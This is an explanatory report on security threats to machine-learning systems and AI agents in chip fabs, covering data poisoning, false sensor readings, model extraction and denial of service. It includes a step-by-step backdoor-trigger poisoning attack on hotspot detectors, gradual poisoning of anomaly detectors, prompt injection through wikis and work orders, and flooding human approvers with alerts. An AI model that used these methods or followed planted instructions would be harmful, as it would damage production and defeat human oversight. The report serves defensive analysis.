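# Security threats to AI agents in chip fabs: poisoned data, false sensor readings, model extraction and denial of service

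## How chip fabs use data, models and AI agents

A chip fab is a factory that makes integrated circuits on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, through hundreds of processing steps such as depositing a film, etching part of it away or polishing the surface flat. The tolerances are so small that fabs have long relied on software to monitor and adjust the machines. Much of that software now uses machine learning. In 2025 and 2026, chipmakers and their suppliers also began adding AI agents, programs that use an AI model to work on a task over several steps and can call other software or change settings.

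All of this depends on data, and four kinds of attack exploit that dependence. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so that the model later makes errors, either generally or on inputs the attacker chooses. Sensor-feed manipulation falsifies the live readings or status data that a model, controller or agent acts on. Model extraction uses a model's answers to queries to copy the model or recover what it encodes. Denial of service overloads or disables a system, making it too slow or unavailable. How much harm any of these could do in a working fab depends on how data moves through it, which is easiest to see by following one batch of wafers.

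### One lot through a deposition step

Wafers travel in lots, usually of 25. Suppose a lot reaches a machine for chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react on a hot wafer and leave a solid film. The machine runs a recipe, which is the list of settings for that step, such as time, gas flow, power and temperature. Simple automatic controllers inside the machine use these settings as targets and hold temperature, flow and pressure steady while the wafer is in the chamber (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018, *A survey of run-to-run control for batch processes*).

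Sensors record the process as the film grows, and these recordings are the sensor traces. Bahadur and da Silva, staff of the chip industry association SEMI, wrote in 2026 that leading machines have hundreds of sensing channels, against dozens per chamber two decades ago. *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Han, Lee and Ko, 2026) describes deposition equipment on Intel's production line that logged chamber temperature, pressure, gas flow and lamp power ten times a second. People who knew the process picked 30 of more than 1,000 parameters as the ones that mattered for film thickness.

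The next step is metrology, the physical measurement of the wafers. In the Intel data, an optical instrument measured film thickness at more than ten points on each wafer. Measuring takes time and the instruments are expensive, so fabs measure a sample rather than every wafer after every step. They plot the results on a control chart, which has limits on either side of the target. A point outside the limits triggers an alarm, and an engineer may then hold the lot.

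Control charts have two weaknesses, according to Liu and colleagues. They assume that measurements scatter randomly around a stable process, which is often untrue, and fabs usually apply them after the fact, so the alarm can come long after the process has shifted. Processes shift when, for example, film builds up on the chamber walls or temperature sensors in hot furnaces degrade. Fabs therefore add run-to-run control, which adjusts the recipe for each run using the results of earlier runs. A run may be a single wafer, several wafers or a whole lot.

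### The run-to-run rule

The standard version treats the processing step as a straight line:

y = c + βu

Here y is the result, say film thickness in nanometres. The recipe setting that the controller may change is u, say deposition time in seconds. The gain β is the change in the result for one unit of the setting, and engineers estimate it beforehand from experiments. The offset c takes in everything else, including the slow drift of the machine. Nobody can measure c directly, so the controller keeps a running estimate of it, a, and revises that estimate after each run k:

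a(k) = λ(y(k) − βu(k)) + (1 − λ)a(k−1)

The term y(k) − βu(k) is the offset that run k alone would imply. The weight λ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much this newest value counts against the previous estimate, a(k−1). The controller then chooses the next setting so that the predicted result equals the target T:

u(k+1) = (T − a(k))/β

For example, a recipe with a target of 100 nanometres, a gain of 2 nanometres per second, λ = 0.3 and an offset of zero runs for 50 seconds. If the chamber then shifts and a film comes out at 96 nanometres, the implied offset is −4 and the estimate moves to −1.2. The next run lasts 50.6 seconds and yields 97.2 nanometres, and the run after that yields about 98. Each run removes 30 per cent of the remaining error.

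The same arithmetic applies to false readings. If the film starts at the correct thickness but every reading is 4 nanometres too low, the controller lengthens the step run by run until the true film is 104 nanometres thick and the reported figure is 100. An engineer would see a brief dip on the control chart of reported figures, and then what looked like a healthy process. A single false reading shifts the next film by only 1.2 nanometres, and the effect then fades. A larger λ would make the controller correct real shifts faster, but also respond faster to false ones.

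Wang and He (2008), in *EWMA Run-to-Run Controllers with Gain Updating*, call this family the most common run-to-run controller in chip manufacturing. (EWMA stands for exponentially weighted moving average, the kind of averaging in the formula for a.) They add that many deposition, etch and polishing controllers hold the offset fixed and update the gain instead, because the gain in those steps is the speed of the process. If the tuning is unstable, the offset-updating controller drives the result further from the target without limit, while the result under the gain-updating controller stays bounded.

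Stability depends on how well engineers estimate the gain. If b is their estimate and β the true value, the offset-updating rule is stable as long as λβ/b lies between 0 and 2. With λ = 0.3, the true gain can be more than six times the estimate before the loop becomes unstable. This assumes that every measurement arrives before the next run. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (Ai, Wong and Jang, 2015) is instead based on the premise that fab measurements are often slow and that operators sometimes skip them. Under its condition for a fixed delay, with the same λ, the true gain can be at most 4.3 times the estimate when measurements arrive one run late, and about 3.4 times when they arrive two runs late.

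Late data therefore reduce the safety margin, but if the gain estimate is correct (b equals β), the rule stays stable at any fixed delay and only reacts late. Ai and colleagues also compare two controllers for irregular measurements. One keeps updating with the latest available measurement, however old, and the other leaves its estimate unchanged until a new measurement arrives.

### Models and the decisions they feed

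Fabs measure only a few of their wafers. Virtual metrology uses a model to predict the measurements of the rest from sensor traces. Han and colleagues trained such a model on 558 production wafers and tested it on 126 others, keeping wafers from the same lot together so that near-identical wafers could not appear in both the training and test sets. The model explained about 72 per cent of the variation in thickness (an R² of 0.7227), averaged over four films. A much simpler neural network reached 0.7106, so the more elaborate design improved the result only slightly.

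The prediction can replace y in the run-to-run rule. Liu and colleagues describe this as the way to correct every run in a factory, since virtual metrology supplies a figure for each wafer. The recipe for the next wafer may then depend on a model's output, which is based on sensor readings that nobody has checked against a physical measurement of that wafer.

Fault detection software uses the same traces to flag abnormal machine behaviour, such as a pressure curve that rises too slowly. The fab then decides whether to stop the machine, hold the lot or send a technician.

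Automatic defect classification uses images to sort wafer defects into types such as scratches, particles or ring patterns. An optical scanner inspects the wafers after certain steps, and when the defect count exceeds a control limit, the fab sends wafers to an electron microscope. The defect type suggests a likely cause, and it helps engineers decide whether to release or scrap the lot and which machine to suspect. *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection* (Kumar, 2026) reports that a newer machine-learning system at the memory maker Micron now detects defect patterns live. A Micron director said its findings differed greatly from those of the company's older classification system, but he gave no figures.

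Lot scheduling decides which lot goes to which machine next. A bad schedule leaves expensive machines idle or keeps wafers waiting, but it does not spoil a film. Suppliers and chipmakers both see scheduling as work for agents. At a June 2025 SEMI workshop on agents, Intel and the software firms Flexciton and Minds.ai spoke on planning and scheduling, Gauss Labs on virtual metrology across a whole fab, and the equipment maker Tokyo Electron on fault detection. The programme is good evidence that companies are interested in agents, but poor evidence of what runs on production lines.

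### Agents in 2025 and 2026

For security, it is most useful to sort agents by what they can do without a person's approval. Some only give advice, others prepare actions that a person must approve, and those in a closed loop act without approval.

Infineon's failure-analysis agent advises engineers who are trying to find out why a chip failed. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes a language model that alternates between reasoning in text and calling tools. Some tools search Infineon's database of past analysis jobs, its internal wiki and a store of specialist documents, and another runs an image model that looks for voids in a chip's moulded package. The engineer receives a written answer with the steps that led to it.

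The team ran more than 2,000 trials on 15 typical questions and had a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, score the answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers. The best configuration scored 3.6, but Mixtral 8x7B wrote those answers as well as grading them. The team then deployed the agent on Infineon's internal cloud, where engineers could try it and rate its replies, but they call it a proof of concept and say that proper user studies are still to come. The language models were open ones from 2023 and 2024, far weaker than those of late 2026, so the score is a poor guide to how well the same design would work now.

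Kaushik (2026) describes SemiFA, a research system that chains four agents together. The first describes the defect in an image, and the second proposes causes, using equipment data and five similar past cases. The third rates severity on a scale whose highest level is an immediate hold on the lot, and the fourth suggests changes to the recipe. The system then writes the report. The whole chain takes 48 seconds on one high-end processor, while Kaushik says an expert may need several hours for the review and report alone.

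Kaushik worked mainly from public wafer maps and synthetic images, 930 in all, and the defect classifier was right on 92.1 per cent of 140 test images. These conditions are some way from those in a fab, where two of the system's design choices would matter. The system gives its recipe suggestions in a structured form that factory software could read directly, so a small change would let the software carry them out. It also files each finished case in the same store it uses for past examples, so a wrong or planted case can shape later reports.

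Intel has gone furthest among the chipmakers that have published details. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran, 2026) describes agents that look after the systems that support the production line, mainly ultrapure water and chillers, but not the machines that process wafers. Organic carbon in the water must stay below 0.7 parts per billion, and exceeding that limit can halt lithography, the step that prints the circuit patterns.

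In Intel's design, gateways and message brokers collect data from sensors and plant controllers every five to ten seconds. Models score each anomaly from 0 to 100. A score above 70 triggers an investigation, one above 85 triggers an alert, and one above 95 can trigger an automatic action such as creating a work order. Agents can access the maintenance system and the command line of the plant control system, through which they could adjust setpoints or valves. Actions with chemical, electrical or environmental risk wait in a queue for human approval.

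Published accounts differ somewhat on how much these agents do alone. Bradley and colleagues write in one place that the system generates work orders automatically once a part's predicted remaining life falls below a threshold, and in another that agents only draft them for a person to approve. In the Korean trade press article *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*, 이 (2026) reported that an engineer always gives the final approval. According to *From Insight to Action* by Seeq, which supplies the orchestration software, the agents may create work orders where an engineer has judged that appropriate, but cannot control equipment directly, alter or delete existing orders, or change permissions.

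Most likely, Intel's agents handle some paperwork without human approval, and the architecture would let agents change setpoints and valves, but the ones Seeq describes do not. Intel has reasons to give them more power. It reports detecting anomalies in its water systems 30 per cent faster and estimates savings of about $7.5 million a year from avoided excursions. Its roadmap aims for plant that runs without staff on site by 2029–2030, still under human governance.

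Fabs have used run-to-run control, a form of closed-loop control, since the early 1990s, and it usually applies new recipes without human approval. An attacker who wants to falsify readings therefore does not need an AI agent to be present. It is unclear how far language-model agents have joined that loop, and claims about this go beyond the evidence. Bahadur and da Silva write that agents have raised throughput by double-digit percentages by changing routing, batch sizes and schedules on their own, but they name no fab. The test-equipment supplier Cohu, in *Agentic AI In Chip Manufacturing* (2026), discusses taking humans out of the loop.

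PDF Solutions, another supplier, is more cautious. Rajendiran's summary of a 2026 keynote by the company's Jonathan Holt describes current systems as semi-autonomous, with people still validating decisions, and the industry as 70 to 80 per cent of the way to full autonomy. No one explains how to measure that percentage. Samsung plans to have AI-driven factories with agents for quality, production and logistics by 2030, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics to shift to AI-driven autonomous factories by 2030* (2026). The plan covers all of Samsung's factories and does not single out chip fabs.

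The clearest published examples of agents running machines come from outside chip production. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), Köhle, Anicic and colleagues put language-model agents in charge of a simulated factory with six modules and set them nine production challenges. The agents diagnosed faults, including hardware failures that triggered no alarm, without any programmed failure handling.

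*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment with equipment closer to that of a fab. An agent wrote recipes for a real sputtering machine, which deposits thin films by knocking atoms off a target. The machine's control software, not the agent, enforced the limits, and a person entered every measurement that counted towards the agent's score. The researchers still recorded sixteen ways the interface between agent and machine failed.

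### Where the four attacks enter

| Point on the data path | What an attacker does there | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Live sensor traces, metrology results, machine status | Shifts, freezes or replaces a reading before a controller, model or agent uses it | Sensor-feed manipulation |
| Stored traces, measurements and defect labels; case libraries that feed later training | Alters or adds records from which a model will learn | Data poisoning |
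| Query screens, programming interfaces, predictions that the fab shares with partners | Collects many answers and reconstructs the model or the process knowledge in it | Model extraction |
| Message brokers, metrology queue, model servers, the engineers' review queue | Floods or disables them | Denial of service |

The entry points for attacks overlap. A thickness measurement corrects the next recipe today, and months later it may serve as a label when the fab retrains its virtual metrology model. A single falsified value can therefore manipulate the sensor feed and later poison the training data. An agent such as SemiFA consults its store of past cases afresh for each report and does not retrain on it, but a planted record there would have much the same effect as a poisoned training example. Attackers can also put instructions for a language model in the wikis and work orders it reads,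 an attack known as prompt injection.

Model extraction targets a fab's know-how and, unlike the other three threats, can succeed without anything going wrong in the fab. Han and colleagues left the actual thickness values out of their paper for confidentiality, but the model they trained ranks which temperatures and pressures matter for each film, and at which point in the process. Kotha, the Micron director whom Kumar quotes, said the data behind the company's models was 80 per cent internal and 20 per cent public. A good copy of such a model would give an outsider some of that internal knowledge.

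Denial of service can target people as well as servers. Seeq says process engineers already receive thousands of anomaly emails a day. If a system relies on a person's approval for safety, an attacker can disable that safeguard by flooding the person with alerts.

### Who could attack, and with what access

Insiders start with the most access. Process engineers, technicians and data scientists hold legitimate accounts and can do damage through ordinary tasks such as entering or skipping a measurement, relabelling a defect image, moving an alarm limit or editing a wiki page. In Infineon's prototype, the language model's instructions are in editable text files, so anyone with write access to that folder can change how the agent behaves. Insiders also know which lapses are routine, and where operators already skip measurements, one more gap draws little attention. But most insiders can reach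 only their own part of the process, and logs identify who made changes.

Equipment suppliers build the machines, their sensors and their control software, and they send updates and service engineers for years after the sale. A dishonest employee of a supplier, or an intruder in its network, could alter readings at the source, before they reach any of the fab's checks. Equipment suppliers usually have this deep access to only one make of machine, while suppliers of analytics software can see data from many machines but have less control over each. Rajendiran notes that worries about intellectual property lead companies to share only the outputs a partner needs and keep the raw data back. This protects the data, but the outputs can still be used for model extraction. Industry security standards for fab equipment set baseline rules for what suppliers deliver.

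An outside intruder starts without access and must get in through a stolen password, an infected service laptop or a weakness in internet-facing software. Fabs have traditionally relied on keeping factory networks separate from office networks, and agents somewhat weaken that separation. In Intel's architecture, devices near the equipment make the fastest control decisions, but the agents run in the company's IT cloud and connect to the maintenance system and the plant controls. An intruder who took over an agent there would have to get past the approval queue to take any high-risk action, but could read whatever the agent reads without approval.

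## Four views of how serious the threats are

Specialists disagree about how much AI adds to the dangers a fab already faces. Engineers who secure factories mostly see the familiar problem of intruders getting into the network. Researchers in machine-learning security think a model can fail even when every network defence has worked. Others worry mainly about agents, which act on what they read. Sceptics think attackers will rarely use these attacks because they have easier methods. Only some of these people work on chip fabs, and the rest argue from other industries, chip-design software or machine learning in general.

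### Industrial security: the old weaknesses matter most

Installing a security update in a fab can make a machine unstable, and the restart can halt a chamber process that takes hours. Many machines also run operating systems that no longer receive fixes. Steven Hsu of TXOne Networks, which sells factory security products, writes in Electronic Design's *Beyond Patching* (2026) that the disruption is often worse than the risk from the flaw. He therefore recommends barriers around the machines. Fabs can divide the network into segments so that an intruder cannot move freely, let only approved programs run, and monitor remote sessions.

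According to SEMI's *Breaking Point* (2026), speakers from across the industry gave examples of what such barriers have to stop at the SEMICON West trade show in 2025. Intruders had entered fab systems through compromised vendor accounts, and insecure remote-maintenance channels had exposed machine interfaces. Ransomware gangs also know that a few hours of halted production can cost a fab millions of dollars. None of these examples involved an attack on an AI model, and intruders with that much access are dangerous whether or not the fab uses AI.

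Barriers should protect the AI too, because an attacker has to reach a database, sensor feed or model server before tampering with it. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, makes this case most strongly, telling Labs in *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that companies following the ISA/IEC 62443 standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". (OT, or operational technology, means the computers and networks that run physical equipment.) The standards divide a plant into zones and allow only explicitly approved traffic between them, so an AI component cannot contact anything outside its zone without permission. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which makes factory control systems, told Labs that AI does not fundamentally change how companies should manage security.

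Reynolds and Coffey were speaking about industry in general in a magazine for food manufacturers. Fab specialists are more cautious, even about isolation. Fahad Golra of Agileo Automation, which makes software for chip equipment, writes in SEMI's *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof* (2026) that segmentation is useful but insufficient. He wants machines and factory computers to prove their identity to each other and protect their messages from alteration, which would stop an impostor from inserting false readings between a machine and its controller. In June 2026 a SEMI task force was still working on this for HSMS, a central protocol for communication between factory computers and equipment.

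Authentication shows which machine sent a reading, but not whether the reading is true, so readings from a tampered sensor inside a genuine machine would pass. Fully isolated fabs are also becoming rarer. PDF Solutions' *A Framework for Securing Data Management, Remote Connectivity, and Analytics* calls the fab with no outside connections "no longer viable", because remote diagnostics, analysis across sites and AI models all need live data. As an analytics supplier, PDF Solutions gains from those connections, but Intel's cloud-based agents fit the same trend.

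### Machine-learning security: bad data can look normal

Conventional attacks usually exploit a mistake in code or configuration, which someone can correct. A model's behaviour comes from its data, so an attacker who can influence the data can change the behaviour without touching the code. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, concludes that the statistical nature of machine learning exposes it to attacks beyond those that threaten traditional software. A 2019 study by Harvard's Belfer Center, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Becomes Much Bigger Issue For AI/ML Chips, Tools*, attributed attacks on AI to limitations in the algorithms themselves "that currently cannot be fixed".

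When a thickness record is sent to a virtual metrology model, a firewall can check where it came from, and a database can check that the sender has permission to write and that the value falls within a plausible range. Neither check can show that this record, together with a few dozen others, will shift the model's predictions for one product. Checking that labels are correct is not enough either. *Bias Busters* (K. Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) addresses an attack in which every poisoned example has its true label. The attack targets models that look for lithography hotspots, the parts of a chip layout likely to print badly.

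Defences are also less certain than in other areas of security. Engineers can often prove that an encryption method is secure under stated conditions, but NIST points out that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. Companies adopt many defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier research on industrial plants that good accuracy in ordinary tests does not show that a model can resist attack. It adds that a realistic attack must respect the physics of the process, which helps the defender. A forged temperature trace, for example, has to agree with the heater power, or the mismatch may expose it.

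Most of the support for this argument comes from outside fabs. NIST's examples of spectacular failures involve cars, road signs and face recognition. For manufacturing, the *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) warns that growing dependence on digital infrastructure makes AI more vulnerable to attack, but the warning is about factories in general.

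The closest work in the chip industry concerns design software. In *The Dark Side*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2022) write that most practitioners in that field are not fully aware of the security problems that machine learning brings. They also note that most design models predict a number or a yes-or-no answer, whereas most security research has studied models that sort inputs into many classes, so many published defences do not apply. Virtual metrology also predicts a number, so many of these defences probably do not apply in fabs either, although many published attacks would not carry over for the same reason.

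### Agent security: software that acts on what it reads

Engineers can specify in advance what an ordinary program accepts and what it may do, but a language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, which is why prompt injection works. PDF Solutions therefore calls language models a "qualitatively distinct category of risk". An attacker might manipulate an agent into exceeding its intended access or disclosing information that it may read but should not share.

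Redman, president of the software firm Ergotech, describes using language models to read tool manuals, maintenance instructions and set-up guides, which vendors supply in inconsistent formats and engineers have had to interpret themselves. He presents this as a benefit, but it also means that the agent takes in text written by many outside companies, and no simple filter can separate a legitimate maintenance instruction from a planted one.

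*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) surveys the weak points of agents connected to physical equipment. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking language models to tools and data. A tool's output can mislead the agent, an outside supplier can change a tool after the customer has approved it, and an agent may hold broader credentials than its task requires. Where agents delegate work to one another, a compromised agent can also use another agent's tools. Network zones would not necessarily prevent this, because the agents would be communicating over a connection the operator had permitted.

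Human approval is a weaker safeguard if the attacker can also forge the evidence the approver sees. Hatami and colleagues add that generative models can produce new sensor readings that are physically consistent and therefore harder to detect than replayed ones. Their survey covers power grids, vehicles and robots as well as factories, and its worked example is a power grid.

People in the chip industry disagree about how much access agents should have. William Wang, chief executive of the design-software company ChipAgents, argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Agentic AI* that an agent should have the same privileges as its user. PDF Solutions wants each agent limited to the minimum its task requires. The stricter rule is safer, because a senior process engineer may have access to hundreds of recipes, and an agent summarising one fault report needs very few. In the same article, Mike Borza,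 a security scientist at the design-software company Synopsys, says that simple agents seem to pose the least risk and that he is more concerned about cooperating agents, whose behaviours may interact. Wang and Borza were both talking about chip design.

Security products are also starting to work with AI agents. TXOne Networks has announced a feature that lets authorised agents use plain language to query its product's data and act on it, within the product's security perimeter.

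### Scepticism: attackers have easier options

Sceptics ask why an attacker would choose such a difficult method. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines attacks that others had presented as realistic. In some cases the attacker had an easier route to the same goal, and in others the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. Defenders could often reduce the risk with ordinary measures outside machine learning. Academics had carried out some of the attacks, and it was unclear whether anyone else would want to.

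The same reasoning applies to fabs. An insider who can corrupt a model's training data may also be able to change a recipe directly, with immediate effect. A thief who can query a model thousands of times may also be able to copy the files. Staff routinely carry recipes on USB sticks, and Electronic Design's *How to Secure a Semiconductor Fab* describes each transfer as an opportunity to steal know-how or introduce malware.

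Researchers also tend to study attacks under conditions that favor the attacker. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), they usually attack a model on its own, although real models sit inside larger systems, and most assume that the attacker knows the model completely. With that knowledge an attacker can compute the model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify any real attacker who does this.

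Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, make a similar criticism of research on poisoning in federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Some published attacks assume that the attacker controls up to a quarter of the participants. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues also think a poisoned model is unlikely when the participants are companies, because contracts bind the partners and professionals maintain their software. Their argument from numbers is weaker in that case, though, because if four chip companies trained a model together, one dishonest partner would make up a quarter of the participants.

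Some people who warn about attacks accept part of this. Xie and colleagues think models that a design company builds and uses in-house are much less exposed than those it buys or sells. They also found that an attacker needs a great deal of inside information to reconstruct a model's training data, including the model's weights and a close estimate of its output for the example being recovered.

The sceptics' case is weakest against an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. Changing a recipe may be simple, but it can trip an alarm or leave a log entry. A rival who wants yield to fall slowly might accept more work to make the damage look like ordinary drift. Some research assumptions also restrict the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* notes that researchers usually require changes to be imperceptible, though real attackers need not meet that requirement. Much of the sceptical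 work also predates widespread agents. Planting a misleading instruction in a document requires no gradients and little skill, so it may now be the easy option for some attackers.

### Where the views agree

These positions overlap more than their advocates' strongest statements suggest. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries, treats access control, auditing and encryption as still necessary for AI systems and adds risks specific to AI, such as prompt injection. The guidance covers all critical infrastructure, but the same reasoning applies to a fab. Authentication and segmentation reduce the number of people who could poison a model, and data checks guard against those who still can, including insiders and suppliers who are deliberately given access.

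Reynolds's claim of "little risk" is harder to reconcile with the other views. It assumes that a plant can keep its AI inside a closed zone, whereas PDF Solutions assumes that AI needs data from several companies and sites. The claim also barely addresses the threat from a trusted person or supplier already inside the zone. How much a fab should spend beyond conventional security depends on five factual questions.

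### The five disputed questions

**Does poisoned data survive a fab's checks?** Borza told Semiconductor Engineering that tampering with the training data for design tools would very probably be discovered, because companies control that data closely. K. Liu and colleagues found that general defences designed for image classification could not be used to protect hotspot detectors from poisoning. Whether poisoned data goes unnoticed in a fab depends largely on how many records an attacker must change and whether later measurements would contradict the altered records.

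**Are false readings caught before they ruin wafers?** A false reading may conflict with other sensors' readings or with measurements of a wafer, which could expose it. An attacker who controls several signals could make them agree. Views differ on how many signals the attacker would need to control and how many wafers a machine would process before the next independent measurement.

**Do language-model agents add risk?** Coffey sees AI as one of many technologies that give attackers more targets, and thinks the usual security programme covers it. PDF Solutions thinks agents need their own controls. The answer depends on how much an agent can do without approval and who can write the text it reads.

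**Is it practical to steal know-how through a model's outputs?** In a book on attacking AI, quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, Ram Shankar and Hyrum Anderson argue that anyone who can use a machine-learning system can replicate it. Stealing files may be simpler, especially since many fabs lack accurate maps of where their sensitive data is and which vendors can reach it, according to SEMI's *Securing Fab Data*. But CISA warns that a model may retain traces of process data that would otherwise be short-lived, so a copied model could reveal information that is no longer in any file.

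**Does losing the AI stop production?** NIST describes attacks that exhaust a model's computing resources just by sending it queries. The damage depends on what the fab can do without the model. CISA advises operators to be able to switch back to conventional automation or manual control, but warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment without it.

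## Can poisoned training data pass a fab's checks?

Poisoned training data can pass checks in experiments. In the best-studied case, the poisoned examples would have passed inspection because each was a valid chip layout with a correct label. But the researchers used chip-design data and recordings from a scaled-down water-treatment plant, and none of their studies reports an attack on a working fab.

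An attacker can add examples to a model's initial training data, or falsify the recent production data used to retrain it periodically. Chip-design researchers have studied added examples most closely, and industrial security researchers have studied falsified retraining data.

### Correct examples with a hidden trigger

Lithography hotspots arise because the features on a chip are smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so neighbouring shapes interfere with each other. Designers look for hotspots before manufacture, while they can still fix them. Optical simulation finds hotspots accurately but takes a long time for a whole chip. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to predict which small squares of layout, called clips, contain a hotspot. The simulator supplies the correct answers for training.

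In *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD* (computer-aided design), Kang Liu, Tan and colleagues at New York University asked whether a dishonest layout designer could teach such a network to overlook chosen hotspots. (This is not the Liu who surveyed run-to-run control.) In their scenario, the company trains the network on its designers' pooled layouts, including the dishonest designer's. That designer cannot alter the network, the training process or the labels, and must follow the design rules, which set limits such as the minimum spacing between shapes.

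The attack has three steps:

1. The insider takes clips that contain no hotspot and adds a small piece of metal, the trigger, to each. The shape already occurs elsewhere in the layouts, connects to nothing and keeps the required 65 nanometres from its neighbours. The clips remain free of hotspots, so the label "non-hotspot" is still true.
2. An honest colleague trains the network on the pool. The trigger turns up in thousands of safe clips, and the network learns to treat it as a sign of safety.
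3. Later the insider adds the same shape to a clip that does contain a hotspot, and the network passes it.

An auditor who simulates every poisoned clip again will get the same labels as before. The clips also pass the design-rule checker, and a person looking at one would see a small piece of ordinary metal. The attack shows up as a pattern across the whole dataset, with the same harmless shape appearing repeatedly in the same position in safe clips. To find it, an auditor would have to guess which of many shapes to look for.

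The group cut an open-source circuit design into clips 1,110 nanometres square, using a free set of design rules for the 45-nanometre generation of chips. The clean training set held 72,363 safe clips and 104,855 hotspots. The group then added 7,586 poisoned clips, about 4.3 per cent of the clean total. These went only into the safe class, so nearly one in ten safe examples carried the trigger.

Before poisoning, the network correctly classified 95 per cent of hotspots and 82 per cent of safe clips. Afterwards it kept its accuracy on ordinary clips, so a normal acceptance test would not have revealed the problem. But it classified 97 per cent of hotspots containing the trigger as safe. It also classified every safe clip with the trigger as safe, a higher share than without the trigger. The trigger evidently outweighed what the network had learned about real hotspots.

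*Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2020), a longer study, repeated the attack with more kinds of network, trigger shapes and shares of poisoned data. Nearly 100 per cent of the hidden hotspots went undetected, even when the poisoned share was very low. This makes it less likely that a large pool of honest data would offset one dishonest designer's poisoned data.

The same group devised a defence that makes slightly altered copies of the training layout clips and simulates each copy to get its true label. Some copies of a poisoned safe clip turn out to be hotspots, and they still contain the trigger. The trigger then appears in both classes, so the network stops relying on it. The defender does not need to know which clips the attacker altered or what the trigger looks like. In the group's test, with under 4 per cent of the training data poisoned, the defence cut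 the attack's success rate from 84 per cent to about zero.

Simulation can also catch hidden hotspots once the network is in use. If a company simulates a random 1 per cent of the clips that the network classifies as safe, and an insider has hidden 100 hotspots among them, the company has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. If there were only one hidden hotspot, the company would miss it 99 times in 100. A larger sample would improve these odds but would take more time, and companies adopt these networks to avoid simulation.

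It is uncertain how far this applies to a fab, because hotspot detection is part of chip design, although the damage would appear in the fab as lost yield. Researchers are still working on neural hotspot detectors, and Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Interpretable CNN-Based Lithographic Hotspot Detection Through Error Marker Learning* that researchers had yet to consider how to interpret the networks' predictions. A trigger would be easier to spot if the detector showed which part of the clip led to its decision.

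A fab's defect classifier also learns from images, so it probably has the same weakness. But its images come from a microscope, whereas a designer can draw any legal shape into a layout file. An attacker would have to alter the stored images or mark the wafers themselves, and later do the same for the defects they wanted to hide.

### Changes made after training

The group had earlier studied an attack that leaves the training data alone. In *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2019) imagined an outside vendor selling a ready-made circuit block. The buyer checks its quality with a hotspot network trained on clean data, and the vendor wants a poor design to pass. The vendor may add only assist features, small shapes that designers normally use to make nearby features print better.

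The researchers generated 10,403 clips for this test and counted a clip as a hotspot if any measured edge would print more than 2 nanometres from its intended place. Changing on average 0.5 per cent of a clip's area fooled the network in up to 99.7 per cent of cases. In simulation, the vast majority of the altered clips were still hotspots. The researchers then trained the network on altered clips with their correct labels, which made it about three times more robust without reducing its ordinary accuracy.

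A vendor who attacks this way must work out suitable changes for each layout, which takes either full knowledge of the network or the ability to send it many clips and see its answers and confidence scores. A company can therefore make the attack harder by keeping the network's details secret and limiting queries. Neither measure would stop an insider who poisons the training data, because the insider needs no access to the network and can reuse one trigger on any number of layouts. Even a thorough audit of the training data would not stop the vendor, because that data is clean.

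### Teaching a detector a false normal

As film builds up on chamber walls and sensors age, a fault detector trained on old data raises more false alarms, so its owners may retrain it on recent data. If an attacker can falsify some of those data, each retraining can shift what the detector classifies as normal a little further.

Suppose a detector accepts any pressure reading within 2 units of a stored average. After each lot, the software sets the new average to nine-tenths of the old one plus one-tenth of the latest reading. An attacker who always reports 2 units above the average never triggers an alarm and raises the average by 0.2 each time. After 40 lots the average has risen by 8 units, and the detector accepts a reading 10 units above the original average.

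Real detectors are harder to move because they learn the relationships among many signals. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) studies autoencoders, neural networks that compress a stretch of sensor readings into a shorter code and then try to rebuild the readings from it. An autoencoder trained on normal operation rebuilds normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large rebuilding error serves as an alarm.

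Their attacker controls one or more sensors and plans a particular lie, such as reporting a low water level while the tank overflows. Without preparation, the detector would raise an alarm. So the attacker first feeds it a series of milder false readings, chosen to solve this problem:

Choose P to minimise E(A, w\*), where

w\* is the w that minimises E(D ∪ P, w)

s(P, w\*) ≤ τ

s(V, w\*) ≤ τ

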